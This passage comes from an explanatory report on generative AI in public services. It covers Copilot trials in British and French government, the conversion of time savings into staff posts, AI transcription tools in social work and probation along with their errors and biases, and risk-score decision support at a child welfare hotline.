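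A plain comparison of the two groups could mislead. If licence holders were more senior, for example, and senior people write more emails, the difference in answers would partly reflect grade. The analysts therefore used a regression, which splits each person's answer into a starting level, an amount for having a licence, amounts for grade, age, gender, job, business area, health and attitude to AI, and an unexplained remainder. The amount for having a licence is the estimated effect of Copilot. In practice, the method compares licence holders with colleagues who are similar in all the other listed characteristics.

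The analysts estimated Copilot's effects on time, job satisfaction and satisfaction with work quality together, because someone whose work goes faster may also enjoy it more. This makes the estimates more precise, but it cannot correct for differences between the groups that are missing from the list of controls. They estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day and raised job satisfaction by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale and people's satisfaction with the quality of their own work by 0.49 points on a similar scale.

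Managers and colleagues had nominated many of the licence holders, and licences went to whoever came first. The department ran no survey before the trial, so it does not know whether the licence holders were already happier or quicker. The two groups were similar in most respects but differed greatly in their interest in Copilot and their experience with AI. When the regression leaves out those two factors, the estimated saving is only 11 minutes.

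According to the department, people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on the tasks in question, so failing to adjust for their keenness hides part of the saving. That may be right, but staff described their earlier interest after months of using Copilot, and the department acknowledges that using it may have changed their answers. Eight of the 19 minutes therefore depend on an adjustment that the trial may have distorted.

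It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measure. The department presents the figure as a daily total, but it looks like an average per task. The analysts made separate estimates for eight tasks, ranging from 9 minutes a day for transcribing or summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. These estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155, more than a third of a working day, which is hard to believe. When the survey asked users directly how much time they saved each day, 30 percent said more than an hour, 33 percent said between half an hour and an hour, and 27 percent said less. Averaging those answers the way the Government Digital Service did gives about 37 minutes.

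The trials' results also differ for particular tasks. In the cross-government trial, officials reported saving 9 minutes on scheduling meetings. The work and pensions department estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, while the trade department's diaries showed a loss of more than half an hour per task, though from only 14 cases. Accurate reports should at least be consistent about whether the tool helps.

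The job satisfaction result is easier to believe, though perhaps not at its full size. A rise of 0.56 points is equivalent to just over half of the users moving up one step on the scale. Staff had a reason to be positive, because they knew their licences were due to run out at the end of March and 77 percent were extremely interested in keeping them. But in the trade department, people who received a licence at random were as satisfied with Copilot as those who had volunteered. Only about 54 of the random recipients returned diaries, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

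Interviews at the Department for Work and Pensions suggest why Copilot might make office work more pleasant. One user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) said it helped them focus when too many people were talking. Another had more time to write code, which was the interesting part of their job. But a third had to go back over what Copilot had found and concluded that it would have been better to do the task by hand.

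### France, and trials that marked the work

France began its official trial a year after Britain, using a chat tool called L'Assistant. According to *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), by the government's reform directorate (DITP), the state's digital directorate issued 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026. Press reports usually give a longer period of ten months. The DITP's behavioural scientists evaluated how officials used the tool and what they thought of it. Participants wrote and summarised documents somewhat faster.

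The trial's 10,000 users do not seem to have used the assistant very often. The digital directorate, DINUM, counted over half a million messages, or about 50 per user, which is probably less than one per working day. *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (Carbon, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the tool, lists the participating ministries as justice, finance, education, culture, higher education and the prime minister's services. The list does not include the ministries for labour and social affairs. The trial ended in June, and on 16 June the government opened the assistant to about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026).

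A better way to separate a tool's effect from its users' habits is to assign the tool at random and mark the work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland in which 143 staff, about 7 percent of the workforce, did one task on understanding documents and one on analysing data. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering result afterwards. They found that generative AI could significantly improve performance and productivity, depending on the task. Results also varied by task in the trade department's much smaller test, which produced good summaries and poor spreadsheets.

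There are few other trials of this kind. In Australia, Leigh and Wong planned to give public servants four fictional policy tasks, two with AI and two without, and have senior officials mark the work (*Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, 2024). They intended to recruit only 10 to 20 people, and the trial registry lists no results. Britain's AI Security Institute has designed a randomised trial of office tasks that need no knowledge of a particular profession, so its results should apply to many jobs but will reveal little about a benefits officer's work. The Australian government's main Copilot trial was much larger, with over 2,000 participants from more than 50 agencies, but the Digital Transformation Agency based its *Evaluation findings* on surveys, consultations and a review of documents.

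The British trials used the Copilot of late 2024 and early 2025. AI models have improved greatly since then, and a repeat of the Excel and PowerPoint tests would probably go much better. Copilot may well save more time now, but offices still have to find a use for that time.

### Forty-three posts on paper

A full-time British civil servant typically works 7 hours and 24 minutes a day, or 444 minutes. Saving 19 minutes a day frees 4.3 percent of that time, equivalent to 43 full-time staff in a department of 1,000.

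| Estimate | Minutes a day | Share of the day | Full-time equivalents per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, average of those who replied | 26 | 5.9% | 59 |
| DWP, with all corrections | 19 | 4.3% | 43 |
| DWP, without interest in and experience of AI | 11 | 2.5% | 25 |
| Government Digital Service, if those who did not reply saved nothing | 9 | 2.1% | 21 |

The two middle rows use the same survey answers. If a finance ministry counts on saving 43 posts instead of 25, the additional 18 job cuts depend on a disputed statistical correction. The conversion to posts also assumes that all 1,000 staff would save as much time as the volunteers did.

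Even if the figure of 43 is right, no manager can identify the 43 people. As the earlier example of 40 staff saving 12 minutes each showed, somebody has to reorganise the work before a post can be cut. That is harder when the saved time is spread across many different jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions licences covered 12 business areas, and 19 minutes saved by an accountant cannot fill a gap in the policy team. Some people save an hour and others save nothing, and managers know this only from what their staff tell them.

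Staff turnover makes cuts more feasible than this suggests. If 80 of the 1,000 leave in a year, the department can leave 43 of their posts empty without anyone losing a job. This could work well in a large team that handles one kind of case, because supervisors can count the cases and see whether fewer people keep up. At Companies House, which registers British companies, staff use Copilot to help with routine customer queries, and any time saved there should raise the number of queries each person answers. In a policy team, which has no such count, leaving a post empty may mean that some of the work stops.

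Turning the saved minutes into time with the public is even harder. A half-hour appointment needs thirty uninterrupted minutes when the claimant is there. Saving two minutes on an email and five on a search does not provide that unless a manager changes the appointment schedule.

The time saved also tends to be in jobs that involve little contact with the public. IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), the French inspectorates for finance, social affairs and administration, estimated how far AI could affect each public sector occupation. Half of France's public employees, such as teachers in front of a class and police officers on patrol, have very little exposure in their direct work with people. Another quarter, including social workers and nurses, have low exposure. About one in seven has significant exposure, mainly in administrative and support jobs. The inspectorates warn that these estimates do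 not predict actual productivity gains. But if most of the savings do arise in back offices, a government that wants more contact with the public has to move money from those offices to hire frontline staff, because giving every employee an AI licence will not be enough.

The cross-government trial included some people who worked with the public. Its operational delivery staff, who include caseworkers, were among the most satisfied users, and around three-quarters of them said that Copilot improved productivity and reduced mundane work. This is the most promising result for claimants in any of these trials, but the trial could not establish what people did with the time they saved. Only 14 of its respondents came from the most junior grade.

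The conversion also omits the costs of licences and training, and the time spent checking what the tool writes. France has a standard method for judging the value of digital projects, but IGAS, IGF and IGA (2026) say in the English version of their report that it leaves out indirect costs, a project's life cycle and whether the project can be scaled up. A ministry using that method could approve an assistant that saves staff time but costs more than the time is worth.

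### Where the time goes

At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 percent of users who answered a question about their saved time said they had spent it on other work. Around 60 percent had also used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. Interviewees mentioned running projects, strategic planning and supporting senior leaders, and one said that some important tasks would never have been done without Copilot. In the trade department, some officials used the time to attend training sessions or take a walk at lunchtime. These are reasonable uses of the time, and some probably led to better policy, but they do not reduce the payroll and claimants are unlikely to notice them.

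Otto and Donaghy (2026), in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, warn that extra capacity may fill up with extra work. They compare it to the M25, the motorway around London, where an additional lane can attract more cars. The trade department's diaries contain a small example, the tasks that people took on only because they had Copilot. Otto and Donaghy also describe cases in which AI saves the writer time but leaves the reader to correct the result, which a survey of writers alone would count as a saving. One civil servant told them about having to return a document to a colleague who had clearly not read it in full.

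Real reductions in staff time may depend more on redesigning a whole process than on giving staff an AI assistant. One survey respondent had helped to automate a process that previously needed more than 100 staff. Automation of this kind removes the work itself, but it also raises harder questions about judgement and accountability, because it may leave no official looking at the individual case.

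### What becomes of the job

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of how public employees experience these tools. It covered 3,362 people in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. About two-thirds had used generative AI at work. In the EU, 65 percent had, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI, so many were presumably using tools their employer had not provided.

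About 80 percent of users said generative AI made them more productive, and 67 percent said it gave them more time for creative or enjoyable work. Nearly a third said it had increased what others expected of them. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that these higher demands may be taking up the time the tools save.

This last finding comes largely from South Africa, where more than half of users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20 percent in each of the other three regions. South African respondents also used AI the most, and over 70 percent of users there said it had changed the scope of their daily work. This could be an early sign of what happens elsewhere once employers get used to the tools. But the South African respondents were also younger and more likely to work in technology, and technology staff in general reported higher expectations. For Britain, the EU and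 the United States, the survey only modestly supports the idea that AI has made jobs more demanding.

Most users of generative AI used it for paperwork. More than 70 percent wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read and edit documents or write reports. In every profession, direct work with the public was the least common use. In social welfare and housing, fewer than half of staff used it, and many of those who did used it for meeting minutes. At the time of the survey, then, staff mostly did not use these tools in conversations with the public. The survey did not cover whether the tools gave staff more time for those conversations.

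The sample limits how far these figures apply. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and its members are probably more comfortable with technology than the average public employee. Everyone answered in English, including the respondents in Germany, Spain and Poland. A third worked in education, only 59 people came from France, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. Comparisons between groups in the survey are probably more reliable than its overall percentages.

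More than half of respondents said there was not enough guidance on using AI. Only 8 percent of British respondents had heard of the framework for generative AI that the British government published in January 2024. But 9 percent of American respondents also said they knew of it, so some people probably ticked names they did not recognise, and the true British figure may be lower. Frontline workers were at least as likely as other staff to use generative AI but knew less about the rules. If a social worker does not know whether a client's details may go into a chatbot, the client bears much of the risk.

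Otto and Donaghy studied more senior staff. They work for the Fabian Society, a left-wing British think tank, and the FDA, a union for public service managers and professionals, which supported the project. They surveyed 2,067 FDA members in August and September 2025 and held three focus groups. Union members may worry more about jobs than their colleagues do, and those who answer a survey on AI may have stronger views about it. Even so, 62 percent expected AI to improve how their department served the public, and 17 percent disagreed.

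The managers were less confident about their own jobs. Forty-six percent expected AI to improve their job satisfaction and 26 percent did not. The Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions were more positive, but they had chosen or been chosen to try one tool, whereas the managers were thinking about everything AI might do to their work. One manager believed their department wanted AI to replace "the work in which humans add meaning and judgement", and did not want to be involved. Someone who took the job for that work would get little satisfaction from producing documents faster.

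Nearly half of the managers were at least moderately concerned about how their department used AI. Of the 1,087 who explained their concerns, 56 percent described harm that might happen, such as job losses, poorer services or fewer chances for junior staff to learn, and 3 percent described something that had already gone wrong. The low figure is somewhat reassuring, though managers may not hear about a mistake in a letter to a claimant. While 29 percent said they had been consulted about AI at work, 66 percent wanted more say in how their department adopted it.

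Otto and Donaghy argue that governments should pay for automation first and cut costs once it works, because productivity often dips while people learn new systems. The Dutch plan leaves little time for that adjustment, since its first savings are due in 2027. They also say that a team that saves time often loses part of its budget and takes on more work, which gives it good reason not to report the savings. They propose letting departments keep a limited share of any gains they can measure and spend it on their workforce. The Copilot trials suggest that these gains would be hard to measure.

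## AI that writes the case record

Most people in the Copilot trials worked in offices, but AI transcription tools have brought generative AI into frontline work. Social workers spend at least 68 percent of their time working on text, according to an estimate cited in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026). They write case notes, enter data, answer emails and prepare papers for meetings, often in the evenings and at weekends.

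By February 2026, 85 local authorities were using the tools in social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Christian charity CARE. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes Keir Starmer's claim that AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. If paperwork means all of that 68 percent, halving it would free about a third of the week. But a transcription tool only writes up the conversations it records, so the worker still has the emails and many of the forms to do.

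The institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, published the main study of these tools, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Interviews with so few people can show what goes right and wrong, but not how often.

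An imaginary home visit shows where the gains and losses arise. A social worker visits an 84-year-old man who lives alone and recently fell, to assess whether he needs help from the council. His daughter is there too, and the television is on.

### Consent and the conversation

If the man agrees to let the worker record the visit, she can put her laptop away and look at him. Solihull Council called its trial of one such tool, Magic Notes, a "gamechanger" for this reason, and social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study also reported paying more attention to the person. The Ministry of Justice's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes a probation officer who welcomed having time to "actually look at the person in front of me". The ministry chose that quotation, but the benefit is easy to believe, since few people like describing how they wash to someone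 who is typing.

It is less clear how freely the man can refuse. He wants something from the council and may not want to annoy the person who will decide whether he gets it. A parent under investigation for neglect has even more reason to agree. Carers surveyed by Meers and colleagues asked whether vulnerable people can consent at all. The recording also captures the daughter, and either of them may say less because of it. Staff surveys will not pick this up, because the worker cannot know what people decided not to tell her.

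An audio recording of a home visit leaves out some of what matters. *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital body language cues* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports a review's warning that these tools can miss clinically important non-verbal signs. In the man's house, these might include a bruise, a smell from the kitchen, or a glance at his daughter before each answer. The worker can describe some of what she notices aloud for the recording ("I see the stairs are quite steep"), but she is unlikely to mention the smell in front of him. She has to add it afterwards, and she may forget if the draft already looks finished.

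### From speech to summary

The tool then turns the sound into text. Speech recognition is less accurate for some accents, dialects and speech disorders, according to research reviewed by Meers and colleagues. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) cites Charlotte Blease, an expert on AI in healthcare, who says errors are also more likely when several people take part, the medical history is complex or the patient speaks little English. Home visits often meet several of these conditions. If a daughter says of her father "he manages fine" and the tool attributes the words to him, he may appear to have turned down help even though every word in the transcript is right.

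Some errors result from how the product works. Ellen Lefley, of the legal charity JUSTICE, says that some tools fill the gaps left by silence or poor audio, according to Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. In an assessment, silence can be informative. If a man says nothing when the worker asks whether he feels safe, a plausible sentence inserted by the tool would hide the fact that he didn't answer.

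Next, the tool condenses an hour of talk into a summary under the headings of the council's template, which requires it to work out what people meant. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 medical consultations through three commercial tools. In one scenario the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. One tool's note recorded the splint as applied. A transcript would have contained both remarks, so a reader could have seen the correction.

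The most serious errors described in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study were things the AI had made up. Social workers reported summaries that mentioned suicidal thoughts when nobody had raised the subject, and CARE notes that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records. The interviews took place in 2025, and better models should make such errors rarer. But even a rare false mention of suicide matters, because a colleague who reads it will feel obliged to act.

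The template can help the man when a transcription tool fills it in. Unlike the Dutch grants office's standard form, the tool accepts the conversation in any order and sorts it afterwards, so the worker can let him start with his late wife and get to the stairs later. She is also less likely to leave a section blank because she ran out of time that evening. But because she no longer sorts the conversation herself, she may never notice that a remark about unopened letters fitted none of the headings and was left out.

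### The same notes about a man and a woman

A summary can also be unfair without containing a false statement. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (London School of Economics, 2025) reports on a test of whether language models describe men's and women's needs differently. LSE researchers took real case notes on 617 people, made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender, and had the models summarise both, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Since the notes behind each pair were otherwise identical, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

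Summaries by Google's Gemma played down women's physical and mental problems. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in summaries about men. Councils ration care by need, so a woman whose summary makes her sound more capable could get fewer hours of help. The bias is visible only across many cases, so a social worker who checks one summary at a time against the case notes cannot be expected to catch it.

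Meta's Llama 3, a model of the same generation, showed no such difference, so the fault was avoidable, and one model's result is a poor guide to another's. Google has since released newer versions of Gemma, and newer models may well do better, but there seems to be no published repeat of the test on the models that councils' tools now use. A council could check fairly cheaply by running the same test on its own old notes, and could repeat it for ethnicity or age.

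The test would have to be repeated whenever the supplier changed the model. Recidiviz, which makes software for American prison and probation agencies, describes a version of this for accuracy in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*. It grades its AI notes as good, partial or bad. The share of bad and partial notes must fall below a limit before each stage of a release, and the limit gets stricter each time. The company grades its own product, but few buyers of transcription tools seem to ask for even this much.

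### How much checking is enough

After the visit, the worker reads the draft, corrects it and signs. Councils and suppliers rely on this review to catch all earlier errors. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers in an Ada Lovelace Institute study accepted full responsibility for what the tools produced, but differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what reviewing them involved. How carefully a family's record is checked therefore depends on which worker visits.

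Time spent checking an AI-written record reduces the time the tool saves. Suppose a worker used to take 90 minutes to write up a one-hour visit. If she reads the AI's draft in ten minutes, she saves 80 minutes, but if she also plays back the whole recording, she saves only 20. A council that reports a large saving may have a very good tool or very light checking, and readers cannot tell which from the time figure alone.

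Workers who read the draft are most likely to catch statements that are clearly wrong, such as a splint nobody fitted. They are less likely to notice omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong. By the fourth visit of the day, a worker's memory of the first may also come partly from the draft. Automation bias also makes errors harder to catch, especially when the prose is fluent and the worker is tired.

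The man and his daughter could also check the draft, at little cost to the council. They were in the room and know better than anyone what he meant. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found errors in the names of drugs and diagnoses. Guillaud adds that patients often spotted these errors themselves. Sending the family the draft would give them some control over the record, but it would also add to their administrative burden, and the man may be too ill or too polite to object. Their check should supplement the worker's, since the families who most need an accurate record may be the least able to correct one.

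### What carers thought

Meers and colleagues tested how much human review matters to the people these records affect. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through Prolific and kept 1,102 after an attention check. Half cared for someone who had received a needs assessment, and a tenth had received one themselves. All read about Alex, who has a chronic condition and trouble moving around. A social worker visits Alex at home for about an hour, and waits when Alex becomes tearful.

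The researchers then randomly gave each carer one of three endings. In the first, the social worker typed notes throughout and used them to decide what Alex needed. In the second, software recorded the visit and produced an AI summary, which the social worker checked and corrected. In the third, the social worker used the summary without checking it. The carers rated their agreement with nine statements about how fair the process was. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

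| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed Alex to express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| told the social worker enough to decide fairly | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| protected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| saw Alex as a person and not only as a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 56.8 | 44.7 | −4.1 |
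| gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| collected only the information it needed | 18.4 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| was impartial | 48.8 | 45.0 | 10.7 |

When the social worker checked the summary, carers rated the process about as highly as typed notes on six of the nine points, with no statistically significant difference in average ratings. They rated typed notes higher on privacy, collecting only the information needed, and treating Alex as a person. When the social worker did not check the summary, carers rated the process lower on almost every point.

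Apart from the typing, the social worker treated Alex the same way in all three versions until the end of the visit. Yet carers who read about the unchecked summary were less likely to think that Alex had been able to express themselves. They seem to have judged the conversation partly by what happened afterwards, which is reasonable because being listened to is worth less if nobody makes sure that the record is right.

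The experiment may slightly underrate the tools, because it did not tell carers that a social worker who isn't typing can pay closer attention. It may also overrate them, because carers in the second group knew that the social worker had checked the summary carefully, which a real family cannot know. The favourable result therefore applies to a level of checking that social workers do not agree on.

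Meers and colleagues also analysed nearly 46,000 words of comments and found four types of attitude. Enthusiasts thought the tools would save time, remember details and let the worker concentrate on the person, but even they wanted a human to check the output. Cautious adopters accepted the tools on conditions, usually consent, a human decision, and a chance for the person to see and correct the summary. Pragmatists disliked parts of the idea but thought it inevitable in a service so short of money. The resistant thought that software could not pick up emotion or tone and did not belong in social care.

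These types describe the range of opinion, and the researchers do not claim that their sample represents all carers. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, reports a more favourable result from workshops with 137 people. After learning about the tool's safeguards, 83 percent felt positive about social workers using it. A supplier's workshop is likely to draw favourable views of its product. Participants also valued the rule that a person must review every summary.

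### Decisions that rest on the record

Once the worker signs the record, other people rely on it. A manager who has never met the man uses it to approve or refuse his care, and a different social worker reads it before the next visit. If he contests the decision, it becomes evidence. The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that inaccurate records could lead to wrong decisions and to professional or legal consequences for social workers. The institute also points out that people use their records to understand major events in their lives. For someone who grew up in care, a file may be the only account of why they left home.

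A recording can make the case record easier to challenge than handwritten notes, because someone can play it back. But Lefley says that some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default, and a family court may not consider the case until long after that. The council then has a fluent summary that it cannot check against what was said. Deletion does protect people's privacy, which mattered a great deal to the carers. A fair compromise would be to keep the audio until the time for an objection or appeal has passed, and to restrict who may listen to it.

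Other software makes old records easier to find. Probation officers in England and Wales can now search case notes by meaning, so a search finds relevant notes even if the wording differs (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, 2026). This could help an officer find a forgotten warning from three years ago, but it would find an invented warning just as easily.

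Summaries can also build on one another. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that if police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files, a probation officer preparing a sentencing report may have less information to work from. The Ministry of Justice is already piloting a tool in the courts that drafts notes of the interview the officer conducts for that report. Each summary might be reasonable on its own, but a detail that one tool omits will be missing from any later document that relies on its summary.

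In some cases the work moves to other people. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried using language models to write witness statements, which saved time for the officers who took them. But the force had to disclose every version, which made more work for its disclosure officer and for the prosecutors. Measuring only the officers' time would have made the trial look like a success.

*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that councils' assessments have tended to put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. Sandwell Council, for instance, estimated that Magic Notes cut administrative time by 63 percent. That saving matters to an exhausted social worker, but the figure doesn't measure whether the man got the right care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current evaluation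 and ethics work "limited and light-touch". In late November 2026, TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *AI in social care* (2026) listed foundational government guidance on the subject for local authorities. Many of those authorities had already been using the tools for a year or more.

### A million and a half probation meetings

The largest deployment is in probation. The Ministry of Justice built its own tool, Justice Transcribe, to record meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. It had summarised over 150,000 meetings by 12 February 2026, according to the ministry's *Justice transcribe report*. After a national rollout in February and March, it had summarised more than 1.5 million by 14 September, and more than 12,000 officers were using it, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

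Officers seem to like it. The June edition of the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that they left more than 63,000 ratings in the app between the launch and early June, averaging 4.7 out of 5, but warns that voluntary ratings may not represent all users. Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026) summarises a case study by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, in which staff reported writing notes faster, keeping better records and engaging better with people.

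The time-saving figures are weaker than they look because they rest on the ministry's assumption that the tool saves about ten minutes per meeting. In the August edition of *Justice Transcribe Data*, the ministry multiplied ten minutes by 1.2 million meetings to get 200,000 hours, a result it called illustrative. It also forecasts a saving of 450,000 hours a year, which would require 2.7 million meetings at ten minutes each. That volume is plausible, since officers used the tool at a rate of roughly 2.5 million meetings a year between June and September. But if the tool saves only five minutes per meeting, both totals would halve. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite a reported 50 percent cut in note-taking time, which fits the ten-minute assumption only if officers used to spend about 20 minutes on each meeting's notes.

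Taken at face value, 450,000 hours is the work of about 260 full-time staff. Spread over 12,000 officers, it is less than ten minutes each per working day. An officer could spend that time talking longer with someone who is struggling, and one officer told the ministry that the tool left more room to "assist, advise, and befriend clients". But the Sentencing Act 2026 will put more people on probation instead of in prison, and Lipsky's account of frontline work suggests that new cases will take up the time. Medical trials also give some reason to doubt that officers will spend it with clients. According to Meers and colleagues, such tools significantly reduced the time doctors spent on documentation but did not change the time they spent with patients, though the doctors may have been more attentive.

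The ministry's published statistics do not include an error rate or any measure of the quality of supervision. Staff reports cannot provide these measures, since officers will not report omissions they didn't notice. Staff can misjudge even the time they save, as the trade department's Copilot trial suggested. A better evaluation would take a random sample of recordings, have experienced officers write their own notes from them, and compare those notes with the signed records. It should do the same for meetings that officers wrote up by hand, because human notes also contain mistakes and omissions, and the tool could turn out to be more accurate.

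The Independent Sentencing Review of 2025 expected AI note-taking to give probation officers more time to build relationships. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, writing for the probation inspectorate, accept that it may, but suggest that taking notes by hand might itself be part of building the relationship. An officer who writes something down shows the person that it mattered, and can show them the page and ask whether it is right. Someone who has told the same story to six officials may value that more than eye contact. Others will be relieved if the officer puts the notebook away, so officers should be free to choose whether to take notes by hand.

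### Is writing the record part of the thinking?

A deeper objection to these tools, which would apply even if every summary were accurate, is that they take over writing that helps social workers think through a case. Meers and colleagues describe writing as central to social work because it is part of how workers make assessments and form judgements. When the social worker writes up her visit, she has to decide which of the things she heard matter. She may find that she cannot explain why she thinks the man is safe at night, or that she never asked who does his shopping. If she is given a finished draft, she doesn't have to do this work and is less likely to notice such gaps.

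Most of this writing is arguably form-filling. Copying a date of birth into another system takes no judgement, and the 68 percent of their time that social workers spend on text includes plenty of emails and data entry. A report written at ten at night is also unlikely to contain the worker's best thinking. If she spends the visit listening instead of typing, she may do more of her thinking there, while she can still ask another question.

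Doctors have also dictated letters to secretaries for generations without losing their judgement. But a doctor who dictates still chooses the words and their order, whereas a transcription tool composes the text as well as typing it. That is a bigger change than relief from typing, and it helps explain why Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* calls for healthcare to adopt the tools more cautiously.

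The reply is right about most of the hours, but the objection holds for a small, important part of the record. A tool can fill in the man's address, his medication and the list of people present with little loss, if someone checks them. The worker's reasons for offering or refusing care are different, because she has to defend them to the man, a manager or a court. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, some tools already generate recommendations as well as summaries. A worker who signs a recommendation she did not work out herself is still formally responsible for it, but may struggle to explain it.

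The account of the visit lies between these two. The choice of what to include shapes the decision that follows, even though the account looks like plain description. There is little evidence on this. The University of Oxford is comparing notes written by family doctors with AI-generated ones, which should show what each leaves out. Researchers would also have to test whether writing the notes affects how workers think about the case. They could do this by randomly assigning visits to handwritten notes or AI drafts, then asking the workers a week later, without the file, what worried them about the person.

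Until someone does that, the worker can avoid most of the risk by writing down her two or three main concerns before she opens the draft. This takes a few minutes and makes her decide what mattered while the visit is fresh in her mind. It also gives her a list to check the draft against, so she may notice if it leaves out the unopened letters.

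## AI advice and automated decisions in individual cases

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the call workers on its child welfare hotline a decision-support system that searched a family's official records and displayed a risk score from 1 to 20. These workers decide whether to send someone to investigate a report, such as a neighbour's call that two small children are alone every evening. The decision formally remained with the worker, but researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much judgement officials in that position still exercise. Recent experiments partly answer that question.

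### What a score does to a decision

Without the score, the worker starts by asking herself how worried she is about the children, but when she sees a 19 on the screen, she is more likely to start by asking whether anything she heard justifies treating the case as less serious than that.

Agreeing with an automated recommendation can be easier than overriding it. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case with one of the highest scores, but could investigate it without approval. Much smaller obstacles can matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

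If a child comes to harm after the worker followed a low score, she can put part of the blame on the score, but if she overrode a high one, she answers for it alone. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) says that officials may follow the computer's advice to limit their own responsibility, while others approve it because they lack the time or skill to do anything else. However, *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. The effect probably depends on what the agency holds them accountable for. Workers have a motive to think if they must explain their reasoning, but they will learn to follow scores if the agency punishes whoever overrode the score before a bad outcome.

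### Curtailment or enablement

*Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, a review article, distinguishes two positions on how technology affects frontline workers. The curtailment thesis is that it reduces or removes their discretion, as in the Dutch grants office, where Bovens and Zouridis described decisions passing to the people who designed the software. The enablement thesis is that technology gives workers and citizens more information to act on. For example, a housing officer who can quickly see that a family has moved four times in a year may spot a problem that would not have been clear from the application form.

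There is evidence that technology can both narrow and widen the discretion of frontline staff. Northcott (2025) reviewed the research in *Automating street‐level discretion* and found several ways technology changes discretion. Ending face-to-face meetings, standardising procedures and monitoring staff more closely all seem to narrow it, while sharing more information could widen it. Staff also find ways to resist standardisation. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that digital tools gave frontline workers more information about people's situations, but workers made only partial use of them and preferred to rely on their relationship with the client.

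De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, ran what they believed was the first direct test of the curtailment thesis, using data on 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Inspectors who worked with automated decision support felt they had less discretion, as the thesis predicts, and they applied rules more strictly. They also paid more attention to the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors, although the researchers had expected them to pay less. The loss of perceived discretion explained neither change. A survey like this cannot rule out that stricter inspectors use the system more. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that software changes officials' behaviour mainly by reducing their discretion.

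Which of the two theses holds seems to depend on how an agency organises the work around the tool. Suppose two offices buy the same risk score. In the first, staff read the full file, see the score, and can depart from it by writing one line of reasons. In the second, they have six minutes per case, see little beyond the score, and must justify every departure to a manager who receives a weekly list of them. Staff in the first office use the score as added information, while those in the second follow it in most cases, although the law may give both the same discretion. The task also matters, because officials had little discretion to lose where one clear rule settles a case, such as whether a car broke the speed limit.

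### When the scores were wrong

An accident in Allegheny County produced unusually good evidence from real work, of a kind that researchers could not ethically create on purpose. After the model's launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, so call workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 to calculate what the scores should have been and compare them with what workers saw and did.

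The workers responded to the tool by choosing different reports to investigate. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. Among cases that belonged in the top band, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

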